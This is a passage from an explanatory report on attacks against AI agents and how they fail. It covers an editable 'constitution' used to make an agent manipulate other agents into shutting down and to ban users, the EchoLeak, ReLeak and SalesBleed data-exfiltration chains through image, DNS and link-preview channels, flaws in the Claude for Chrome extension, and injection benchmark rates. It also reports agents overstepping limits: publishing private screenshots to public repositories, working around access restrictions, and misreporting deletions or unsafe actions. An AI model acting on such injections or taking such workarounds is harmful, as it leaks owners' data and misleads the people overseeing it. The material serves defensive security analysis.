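Storage can also run out. Shapira asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The agents contributed little to that failure, since anyone can flood a mailbox, but they created the growing memory files themselves and did not tell their owner about them.

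### A constitution that an outsider could edit

Negev Taglicht, another outsider, invited Ash to co-write a constitution, a set of rules for running the Discord server. They kept the text on GitHub in a document that Taglicht could edit, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.

Taglicht later added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own customs. On one of them, Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Taglicht then reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, and Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to get it to shut down. Taglicht also added a table of banned members with invented offences. When he asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including Shapira. Ash also gave Jarvis the link and explained the rules, though neither Taglicht nor the constitution had told it to.

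Ash refused about half the time, according to the revised text of the paper, although the first version gives the impression that it obeyed readily. After a refusal, Taglicht reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. An attacker who can keep editing a document can use each refusal to improve the next attempt.

This attack lasts because it uses the agent's memory. An instruction in an ordinary post works only while the post is in the model's input, but one in a memory file comes back in later sessions among the owner's own notes, like the planted checklist line that Irregular warned of on Moltbook.

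Because Ash stored only a link to the constitution, Taglicht could change the rules without accessing Ash's machine or persuading it to save anything new. An owner who inspected the constitution on the day Ash saved the link would have found no holidays in it. Reading the memory file later would not have helped much either, because the line with the link never changed.

Irregular reported no actual case, but Taglicht's experiment comes close to one. OpenClaw gave the model the link, but Ash still had to open the document, and it did so after a reminder. Taglicht had a lasting way to influence the agent, but he still had to act to use it. If the link had been on the checklist for Ash's heartbeat, the agent might have opened the document without him.

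*AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated test of OpenClaw and similar agents, measured the two stages of such attacks separately. A strategy that spreads instructions through memory succeeded in 19.0 percent of attempts to plant them in OpenClaw. At the later stage, when the agent relied on the corrupted memory, the success rate was 66.7 percent. The rates for Nanobot, a similar program, were 23.8 and 69.0 percent. Models seem more likely to follow instructions in their own notes than in a stranger's message, so it is better to place a defence at the point where the agent writes to memory.

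When Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files, they remained in the history of the current session, and a second researcher soon caught Ash using information it had reported as deleted. An owner who finds a planted instruction therefore has to remove it from the files and start a new session. If the agent has passed a link to other agents, as Ash did, their memories need checking too.

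### The attacks that failed

On 10 February, the day of the display-name attack, another researcher tried to make Ash spread a malicious message to other agents. The researcher disguised the message as an urgent system update and wrote its instructions in Base64, an encoding that people cannot read at a glance. Ash decoded it, identified an attempt to steal data and refused. The researcher then put the instructions in a photograph of a noticeboard, typed fake commands to switch off the safety settings, and wrapped requests in tags that imitated administrator messages. Ash rejected more than 14 variants.

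Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash responded to the meaning of the requests, not their format. That fits these attempts, but within a day or so of them, the same agent gave control to an impostor who had changed their display name. More likely, Ash recognised disguised text and fake administrator tags because models see many examples of these well-known tricks in training. Ye and colleagues' finding about memorised attacks supports this. The impostor and the person who wrote the constitution used ordinary, polite sentences that matched no known pattern.

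Ash also refused to send Shapira an email with a forged sender address, first when she presented the task as a test of its skill and again when she called it a harmless exercise. Forging an address is a recognised offence, and Ash named it in its refusal.

After Jarvis gave Jannali the bank details, Jannali said the account number was wrong and asked the agent to correct it in the stored email. Jannali argued that the designers must have intended such access, but Jarvis kept to its normal mail tool and declined. Jarvis shared a disk with the mail server and could have made the change, so the refusal depended on the model alone. Jarvis had been much more willing to read the owner's mail than to alter it.

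In a different kind of impersonation, Gabriele Sarti emailed Doug and Mira from his own address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the story. They asked Andy on Discord whether it was still him, and he said yes.

"Agents of Chaos" criticises this check as circular, since a thief in control of the Discord account would have given the same answer. The criticism is correct but a little harsh. Trusting one established account over an unknown email address is a sensible rule, and it stopped the actual attack. The rule would fail if someone stole the account, and it would shut out an owner who had lost access to it.

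In the last case, Shapira attempted an attack by asking both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them. Mira replied that it would refuse such requests in future. Ash's memory had contained the link to the hostile constitution, but the team found no lasting record of Mira's new policy in its memory files, so the policy may have ended with the session.

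The agents could also teach each other useful things. Doug had learned to download research papers and, when asked, helped Mira do the same on a machine with different software. Jarvis received the hostile constitution through the same kind of exchange.

### What better engineering could fix

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into two kinds. Contingent failures come from immature design, and better engineering will probably remove them. Fundamental failures may require a different architecture. They class prompt injection as fundamental because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens. They give the display-name attack and the constitution as examples. They acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and that one failure can have both contingent and fundamental parts.

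The distinction can be tested by asking what ordinary software could have done in each of the five main cases without a better model.

| Case | What ordinary software could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets the inbox list | Open the mail tool only for requests from the owner's account | Assistants that need the owner's mail to answer strangers |
| A stranger gets bank details | Apply the same rule, and filter out account and identity numbers | Private facts with no fixed format, such as an illness |
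| Tasks without an end | Give every scheduled task an end date and a spending limit | Useful long tasks that the limit cuts short |
| The changed display name | Check the account's permanent ID before the model sees the message | Stolen accounts, and services with no permanent ID |
| The editable constitution | Stop outsiders' conversations from changing memory, and save copies instead of links | Outside documents that the agent must follow as they change |

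The endless tasks are plainly contingent, and the display-name attack looks more contingent than *Agents of Chaos* allows. Ash misjudged who was speaking rather than mistaking data for an instruction, and Discord had the sender's account ID available. The paper suggests writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to remember to compare the IDs. A program that compared them before the model received anything would not depend on the model. The paper's counterargument is that agents work across many services, some of which offer no reliable ID. This is a fair objection to a general solution, but it does not make the attack on Ash fundamental.

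The constitution is a better example. On the website, Shapira and colleagues go further and argue that no improvement in the model would stop an agent from trusting a document at an address that someone else controls. This is too strong, since Ash refused about half the time and a better model might refuse more often. But that might still not be enough, because Taglicht needed only one version that worked. The fixes in the table are more reliable because they remove an ability, in this case the ability to follow a document that can change.

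The two leaks fall in between. An owner who wants a private assistant can block Jannali's method by closing the mailbox to everyone else. An owner who wants the agent to handle enquiries from strangers cannot do that, and has to rely on the model to judge what each person is entitled to know. Whether a failure is fundamental therefore depends partly on the agent's job. Engineering can prevent most of these losses if the agent has a narrow task, but far fewer if it has to deal with everybody.

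### How far the results carry

These are single demonstrations, chosen from a larger number of attempts that the team did not fully record, so they don't provide failure rates. They also can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was safer than Kimi K2.5, because the researchers tried different things on different agents. Newer models have since replaced both.

The agents had unusually wide permissions. By default, OpenClaw does not give an agent unrestricted use of the command line. According to its security advice, the program is not meant for several users, and strangers should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues concede that they did not follow this advice. All five main cases took place wholly or partly through direct conversation with outsiders, so an owner who kept everyone else out of the chat would have blocked most of what the researchers did. Email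 is harder to close to strangers, because an assistant that handles it has to read what they send.

Software faults may have made the agents look safer, because an agent with a working heartbeat would read more outside text with nobody watching. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, and people started most of the agents' actions. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely set up scheduled work unless their owners told them to.

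The paper's corrections are a reason for caution about the early press coverage, some of which appeared within days of the first version. They also count in the study's favour, because readers can check many of its claims against the chat logs and session records the team published.

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the study on newer models. The nearest later work is *Agent Meltdowns*, in which Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an attacker. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or opening a web page, and simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a refused permission. Most of the runs used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, with smaller tests of Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.8. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error, or 64.9 percent, the agent did something the team rated as a medium or severe breach, such as searching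 files outside the task or getting around an access restriction. In half of those runs, it did not report the unsafe behaviour to the user. Making the model reason for longer did not reduce the breaches.

The team chose the errors and a language model did much of the labelling, so the figure does not show the rate in everyday use. It does suggest that drastic workarounds and misleading reports, two behaviours seen in Ash, are not limited to the models of February 2026. The experiment involved no outsiders, so it did not test whether newer models mistake a stranger for their owner.

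In one trial run, an agent running on GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

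## EchoLeak and SalesBleed: company data leaked by assistants that read outside messages

Unlike the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which took requests from strangers, Microsoft 365 Copilot takes questions only from a company's own employees. Copilot is the assistant that Microsoft builds into Outlook, Teams and its office programs. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could still use Copilot to take confidential text from a company by sending the company one email.

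They named the attack EchoLeak and published it that June. In September 2026 another security team, Zenity Labs, disclosed SalesBleed, a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce. The hostile text arrived through a form on the company's public website. Both are zero-click attacks, which work without the victim opening, clicking or approving anything. Neither assistant needed a tool for writing to outsiders.

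### How an unread email reached Copilot's answers

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history. It adds the most relevant passages to the model's input, next to the question. The search includes mail from outside the company.

Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how the Aim team used this. The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot about, say, parental leave, the search returns part of the email along with the company's own documents. To make this more likely, the team wrote one long email with sections on many subjects that staff ask about. They did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but the email came up in response to questions on various topics.

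The email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Microsoft's classifier checked incoming text for such instructions, but the email was worded like a business request addressed to the employee, and the classifier let it through.

The text still had to leave the company. As Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out, Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the answer on the employee's screen. Microsoft had two safeguards at this point:

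- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing a link. Images got through the same gap, and a browser requests an image as soon as it displays an answer.
- A browser rule allowed images only from a list of approved sites. One of these belonged to a Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams asked the attacker's server, which recorded the address with the stolen text in it.

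An early version of the team's attack worked only if the employee clicked a link, and another only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The final version, which went through Teams, required neither. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the email included an instruction for Copilot not to name it as a source.

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, but it worked only when an employee used Copilot and the search returned the email. This was little protection, because employees are expected to use Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a Copilot leak that required one click. Training staff to avoid suspicious links might prevent some attacks of that kind, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak.

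The attack could take anything in the model's input during the conversation, including earlier messages and the files Copilot had just retrieved. Copilot can read only what the employee can read, so the attack did not expose the company's whole file store. The damage therefore depended on which employee received the email, and an attacker would have gained more from a finance director than from a trainee.

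Ravia calls the fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation makes the model draw on data from inside it. The term is useful because a program could check for such a violation by tracking where each passage came from, whereas a filter for hostile wording has to recognise endless variations. However, a rule against combining outside text with internal data could also block legitimate requests, since employees often want Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal budget.

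### Microsoft's repair and the return of the attack

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure, and customers did not have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the kinds of links and images that EchoLeak used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's searches in some contexts. Excluding the messages protects better than the filter, but Copilot then misses any useful information in them.

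Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings are based on the attack needing no privileges or user action.

EchoLeak has no known victims. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not reach sensitive user data. Microsoft benefits from this conclusion, but it is well placed to check because the stolen text would have passed through its own Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. The term fits the product, which companies were using, but only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

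The basic method was not new either. Willison (2025) wrote on the day of the disclosure that a dozen products had already had similar leaks, in which an injected instruction hid private data in a link. EchoLeak's main advance was that it didn't need the user to click the link and got past several safeguards in a row.

The repair did not last. In December 2026 the same research group, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the employee did not have to open, and took effect the next time the employee asked Copilot for something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and program code. The code ran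 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outbound traffic but did not.

Fixing one image route may do little to stop leaks. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), the browser sent the data to the attacker through Bing, which was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft seems to have closed the gap in Teams while another approved service could still forward requests.

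Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no customers harmed through them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the discovery of three new routes in a product Microsoft had already repaired supports its complaint.

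### A sales enquiry that queried the customer database

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a "lead", a record of someone who might buy. Its Agentforce agents can read these leads and help staff follow up.

In SalesBleed, an outsider submitted an enquiry containing hidden instructions, and Salesforce stored it like any other lead. When an employee later asked an agent to deal with the lead, the model followed the hidden instructions. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attacker needed neither a Salesforce login nor a stolen password. The agent already had permission to read the data.

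Those permissions extended beyond leads, and in Zenity's demonstration the agent also searched the table of existing customers and collected company names and deal sizes. Zenity notes that an attacker could have used the instructions to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. An agent that only summarises new enquiries does not need the records of existing customers, so narrower access would have limited the loss even if the injection had worked.

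Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard was meant to remove links and images that point to unapproved sites. The Russian report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the check misread certain addresses and let them through. The agent could then place customer data in the address of an image, which the employee's browser requested automatically. Agentforce could display a notice that it had blocked the content after the browser had already sent the request.

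Poireault says the data left through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. A computer has to look up the name before it can load anything from the site. It sends the request to a server called a resolver, which the employer or an internet provider usually runs. If the resolver does not have the address stored, it queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for that site.

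An attacker who owns a site can run that last server and record every name it receives. Owners can also put extra words in front of their site's name, as many companies do with "shop" or "mail". If the extra words are a customer's name and the size of a deal, the lookup itself sends them to the attacker, even if the page doesn't exist. A firewall that blocks the connection to the site may act too late. A full name can hold only about 250 characters, but that is enough for both details, and the agent can trigger more than one lookup.

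Antipov instead describes the request for the image reaching the attacker's server. Both accounts can be true, because a browser looks up an unfamiliar site's name before loading an image from it. Blocking the image request stops the leak Antipov describes, but stopping a leak through DNS requires removing the image's address before any software looks it up.

The researchers also found that data could leak through Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. When a link appears in a message, Slack fetches the address to build a preview. If the link contained customer data, that data reached the attacker's server as soon as the link appeared in the chat. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* had already reported the same problem with agents in other messaging apps.

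Slack also created a control risk because Agentforce could reply in a company's discussions there without asking the employee to confirm and without showing clearly who had started the action. A stranger's sales enquiry could therefore make the agent post a phishing message, meant to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. Colleagues would probably trust this message more than an outside email because it came from their own company's agent.

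A hostile lead also stays in the database, so the instructions get another chance to work each time someone asks an agent about it.

### What Salesforce fixed

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs check on 18 August, and by 20 August it had changed Slack messages to show who was behind them. By 21 September it also required an employee to confirm risky actions before the agent took them in Slack. The Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) found no sign in public material that anyone had used SalesBleed against a real company. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because a company that lost data this way might not have noticed or disclosed it.

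These repairs blocked ways for data to leave, but the agent still reads text that strangers submit through the form. A malicious lead that gets past the model's defenses could presumably still distort the agent's summary of a customer, or make the agent propose a Slack message that a busy employee approves.

In July 2025, the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, an earlier attack on Salesforce that entered through the same Web-to-Lead form as SalesBleed (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce responded by enforcing Trusted URLs and securing an expired domain that attackers could have used. SalesBleed later bypassed Trusted URLs, the main part of that fix. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that, between ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, Capsule Security used public forms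 to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents. Both companies patched those flaws too.

### How an assistant without a "send" tool can send

Suppose a document in the model's input says that a company will bid £40 million for a rival. The model writes an answer that includes an image whose address ends in "40-million-bid". No such image exists, but the browser still tries to load it, which sends the address to the server. The server's owner can then read the text in a log.

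The owner therefore can't reliably tell from a list of an assistant's tools whether the assistant can communicate outward, which is one of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. The owner also has to consider every program that handles its output.

| Channel | What carries the data | When it leaves | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The web address | Someone clicks | Remove outside links from answers |
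| Image | The image's address | The answer appears on screen | Allow images only from sites that cannot pass requests on |
| Link preview | The web address | A chat service builds the preview | Turn off previews for the agent's messages |
| DNS lookup | The site's name | Software looks up the name | Remove the address before software processes it |
| Message | The text of an email or chat post | The agent sends it | Fix the recipients, or have a person approve each message |
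| Form entry | The words typed into a web page | The agent submits the form, or the page reads what it types | Limit the sites on which the agent may type |
| Program code | A request made by the program | The code runs | Run code without any network connection |

The person who sets up the agent sees only messages and form entries as ways to send data out. Software makers added the other channels for convenience long before AI assistants existed, when whoever wrote a page or message normally chose its links and images. An injected instruction lets a stranger choose them while the model has private data in its input.

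Lists of approved sites are safer than filters that look for bad addresses, but they fail when an approved site forwards requests, as Teams did. Whoever writes the list needs to know what each site can do as well as who runs it. Most companies can't practically check this in a vendor's product, because the vendor writes the list. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak.

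Leaks are also harder to detect when the web request carrying the data starts outside the company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with access to a Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find private data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained it. The visit came from the service's computers, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or the employer's records of office machines. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

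### PixelLeak: a leak with no attacker

In late September 2026, days after the SalesBleed disclosure, the security company Glow reported in *PixelLeak* that AI coding agents had publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on GitHub. The leak it described involved no outsider.

The cause was a developer's routine request that an agent change the look of a program and attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. The code was in a private repository, a project folder that only approved people can open. People could attach an image there by dragging it into the web page, but the agents worked through GitHub's command-line program, which accepted only text. According to Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, the agents got round this by creating a public repository, uploading the screenshots to it and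 linking to them from the private review.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running on the model Opus 5. Its researchers asked for a new header colour in a Minesweeper game and for proof that it looked right. The agent wrote in its reasoning that reviewers would not be able to see images stored in the private repository and that the developer wanted no extra files there, and concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere. It met both explicit requirements but missed the unstated one, that private work should stay private. Much the same happened in the near miss that Anthropic described among its own staff, when Claude tried to publish a report that would not upload.

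Some of the images contained sensitive information. Those from a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees showed a utility company's billing records, which were still public when Glow warned the manufacturer. Those from a financial firm included a screen for withdrawing a named client's dollars. EchoLeak and SalesBleed have no known victims, but in these cases strangers could see private information. It is unclear how many people besides the researchers found it.

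The workaround also spread. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and some agents found it by themselves. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week. They then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. These agents wrote the harmful instruction themselves, whereas the worry on Moltbook was that a stranger might plant a lasting one in an agent's files.

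All the figures come from Glow, which sells security products for AI. The laboratory test makes the explanation credible, but one demonstration does not show how often agents use this workaround.

Most of the protections against EchoLeak and SalesBleed would not have stopped this upload. The request came from the developer, so a detector for injected text would have found none, and keeping outside emails and form entries away from the agent would have made no difference. Filters on links and images in the assistant's answers would have missed the upload because the agent made it by running a command. A list of approved sites would almost certainly have included GitHub, since the developers needed it for their work. CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted content, would not have helped if publishing the images was part of the plan.

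Limiting the agent's permissions would have worked better. An agent whose GitHub access covers one private repository cannot create a public one, and requiring a person to approve anything public would at least have given the developer a chance to notice. But the company could not rely on its own GitHub settings to enforce these limits, because in 93 percent of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username, outside the company's control and usual checks. Automatic scanners for leaked secrets also offered little help, because they read text, not images.

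GitHub's command-line program can now attach images, according to Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), an AI-generated article. That removes the original reason for the workaround, but agents with the old method saved as a skill may keep using it until someone deletes the skill file.

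## Browser agents: how often a web page can steer them

Copilot and Agentforce read outside text that arrives in a company's own systems, such as an email or a sales enquiry. A browser agent reads pages from anywhere on the web and acts through the accounts its user is logged in to. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, is an extension (a small program added to the browser) that can read pages, click, type and run code from a sidebar. The security company Koi says it has more than 3 million users.

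### Why a logged-in browser is a hard case

When someone logs in to a mail service, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user. The browser sends the cookie back automatically, so the user does not have to log in again for every page. An agent in that browser does not need a password either, and its clicks look like the user's to the mail service.

Browsers normally keep sites apart, so code on a shop's page cannot read an email that is open in the next tab. A browser agent crosses that boundary in its normal work. Suppose the owner of the cycling assistant asks a browser agent to compare reviews of bike lights, and one review contains an instruction to open the owner's mail and paste one of the emails into the review form. The agent can reach the mailbox, so it could carry out the instruction.

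The reviewer does not need to control the shop's site. Strangers also write comments, adverts and product listings on reputable sites, so restricting the agent to those sites removes only part of the risk.

Anthropic says browser agents are also hard to protect because they can take many kinds of action, such as opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files. An attacker who influences the agent can use any of these. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot could only write an answer. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* adds that Claude for Chrome always stays logged in, which gives it continuing access to services such as Google Drive, Slack and a company's internal tools. It also reports that researchers got Claude to run code in the browser, which could let an attacker act as the user.

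### Three flaws in Claude for Chrome

Koi found that any website could send Claude for Chrome a prompt as if the user had typed it. The extension accepted messages from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted an Arkose Labs CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from programs) with a fault that let outsiders run their own code in it. An attacker's page could load the CAPTCHA invisibly and run code there that sent a prompt to the extension.

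The user only had to visit the page and would have seen no sign of the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the attacker could then have stolen access tokens, read the user's conversations with Claude or sent emails in the user's name. After Koi reported the flaw in December 2025, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from claude.ai itself. Arkose Labs also fixed its CAPTCHA.

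Messages from claude.ai could still come from other browser extensions, which can run scripts inside the pages a user visits. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX showed that Claude for Chrome acted on messages from such scripts, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. LayerX's test extension, which had asked for no special permissions, could give Claude any prompt, get past its requests for confirmation and act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

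In May Anthropic limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so a rogue extension could no longer write its own prompt. Three of the tasks are practice prompts for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

A rogue extension could still start one of the nine tasks, as Manifold Security found the same month and published in July. Claude for Chrome starts a task when it registers a click on a particular button in the claude.ai page. Browsers record whether a person or a script produced each click, but Claude for Chrome did not check this. A rogue extension could create the button, fake the click and open Claude's panel with the Gmail task loaded. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's May repair changed which tasks an outsider could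 request but did not stop outsiders from making requests.

By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads any mail. If "Act without asking" is on, the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with that setting on. This flaw, which lets a rogue extension start a task, is less serious than ClaudeBleed because the extension cannot simply order Claude to forward the mail to a stranger.

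Manifold also found that a setting in the address the extension uses to open its own panel can turn off every approval. A red warning appears only after the session has started. Outsiders cannot currently set that address, but another flaw could let them, and the forged click would then work silently in the default mode too.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and closed both reports. Anthropic said that its report on ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the forged click, and that the extension turns off approvals only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended.

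Anthropic's second answer is reasonable as long as no outsider can reach the setting. Its first answer is harder to defend, because Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, yet on 7 July Manifold found the faulty code unchanged, eight releases after the version it had first tested. The Hacker News unpacked the same release and confirmed this. Manifold proposed fixing the forged click with a single line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts, but Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July.

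These attacks send the prompt through the channel for the user's own requests, so they don't have to fool the model. Even a model that ignored every instruction on a web page would have followed Koi's prompt. Manifold got the same result with three Claude models. An owner can reduce the risk by leaving approvals on and removing extensions that can read or change data on claude.ai.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists Manifold's finding as one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days that July. Developers publish success rates for the more familiar attack, in which the content the agent reads contains the instruction, but not for flaws of this kind.

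### What the tests measured

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes five tests of prompt injection. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the figures below are for the previous version.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Scenarios and tries | Could attackers adapt? | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
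|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each | Only to an older model, Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of tries, 10 scenarios | None |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 tries each | Yes, to these scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each | To these scenarios, using earlier Claude models | 9.26% of tries, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of tries, 18 scenarios |
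| Coding, stronger attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each | To these scenarios, with longer training | 56.87% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios, up to 15 tries | No, a fixed set of 1,804 attacks | 0.1% on one try, 1.0% within 15 | No figure |

For its browser test, Anthropic built 110 environments in which the model was certain to encounter an injection attack, either in a page's text or in a screenshot. Professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and a program checked whether each injection achieved its goal. All 29 successes came in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity.

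That test used auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which its coding agent also uses. Auto mode combines probes, which flag likely injections in tool results, with a second program that can block the agent's next action. The computer-use and coding tests used only the probes. In computer use, the agent operates a whole desktop through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The results for coding are much worse, partly because the attacker was much stronger. The security company Gray Swan supplied Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and trained it on the same 40 scenarios later used to test the new models. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact set-up or get 200 tries. The browser attackers had neither advantage, so the zero in the table may be due as much to the weaker attack as to the agent's resistance.

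Gray Swan's benchmark comes from public competitions in which people try prompt injection attacks on leading models. The company kept the attacks that worked on many models and built scenarios around serious harms, such as stolen data, deleted files and unwanted payments. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers helped create the benchmark. It has no browser category, and the nearest equivalent is computer use. In that category, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 4.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1, four times the overall rate.

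Other companies' models did worse on the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2 percent of the time against the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24 to 53 percent of the time against most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic decided which results to publish. Anthropic reasonably left out models that contestants had targeted directly, because attacks made for a model work unusually well on it, but the table therefore omits the models people had tried hardest to break.

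OpenAI and Google have published less data that an owner could compare with these figures. VentureBeat noted early in 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates grow when an attacker keeps trying. When the testing company Promptfoo measured this growth for jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent over longer conversations. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but the rise illustrates why the success rate for a single attempt can mislead.

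Attacks on Anthropic's browser agents have become less successful. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome against an adaptive attacker that had 100 tries in each environment. With the model alone, attacks succeeded 13.8 percent of the time against Sonnet 4 and 8.0 percent against Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards cut these rates to 2.0 and 1.4 percent. In July 2026 no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.

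These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement, because the attackers and scenarios changed along with the models. For example, on the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0 percent of the time in July and 4.8 percent in September, when Anthropic's results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The rate for Fable 5 rose from 2.8 to 6.5 percent. Anthropic had also begun testing with filters that pass some requests to older models, but it found that this did not raise the success rate on this benchmark. The newer attacks probably explain most of the increase.

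A fairer comparison would change one thing at a time. Salbego (2026) proposes a method that does this in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*. It uses adaptive attacks and is drawn from a study of 14 models.

### How to read a low rate

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − p, so all N attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

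| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 2.64% | 23% | 93% | Over 99% |

A rate of 0.1 percent looks negligible, but an agent that meets 1,000 such attacks will more likely than not follow at least one.

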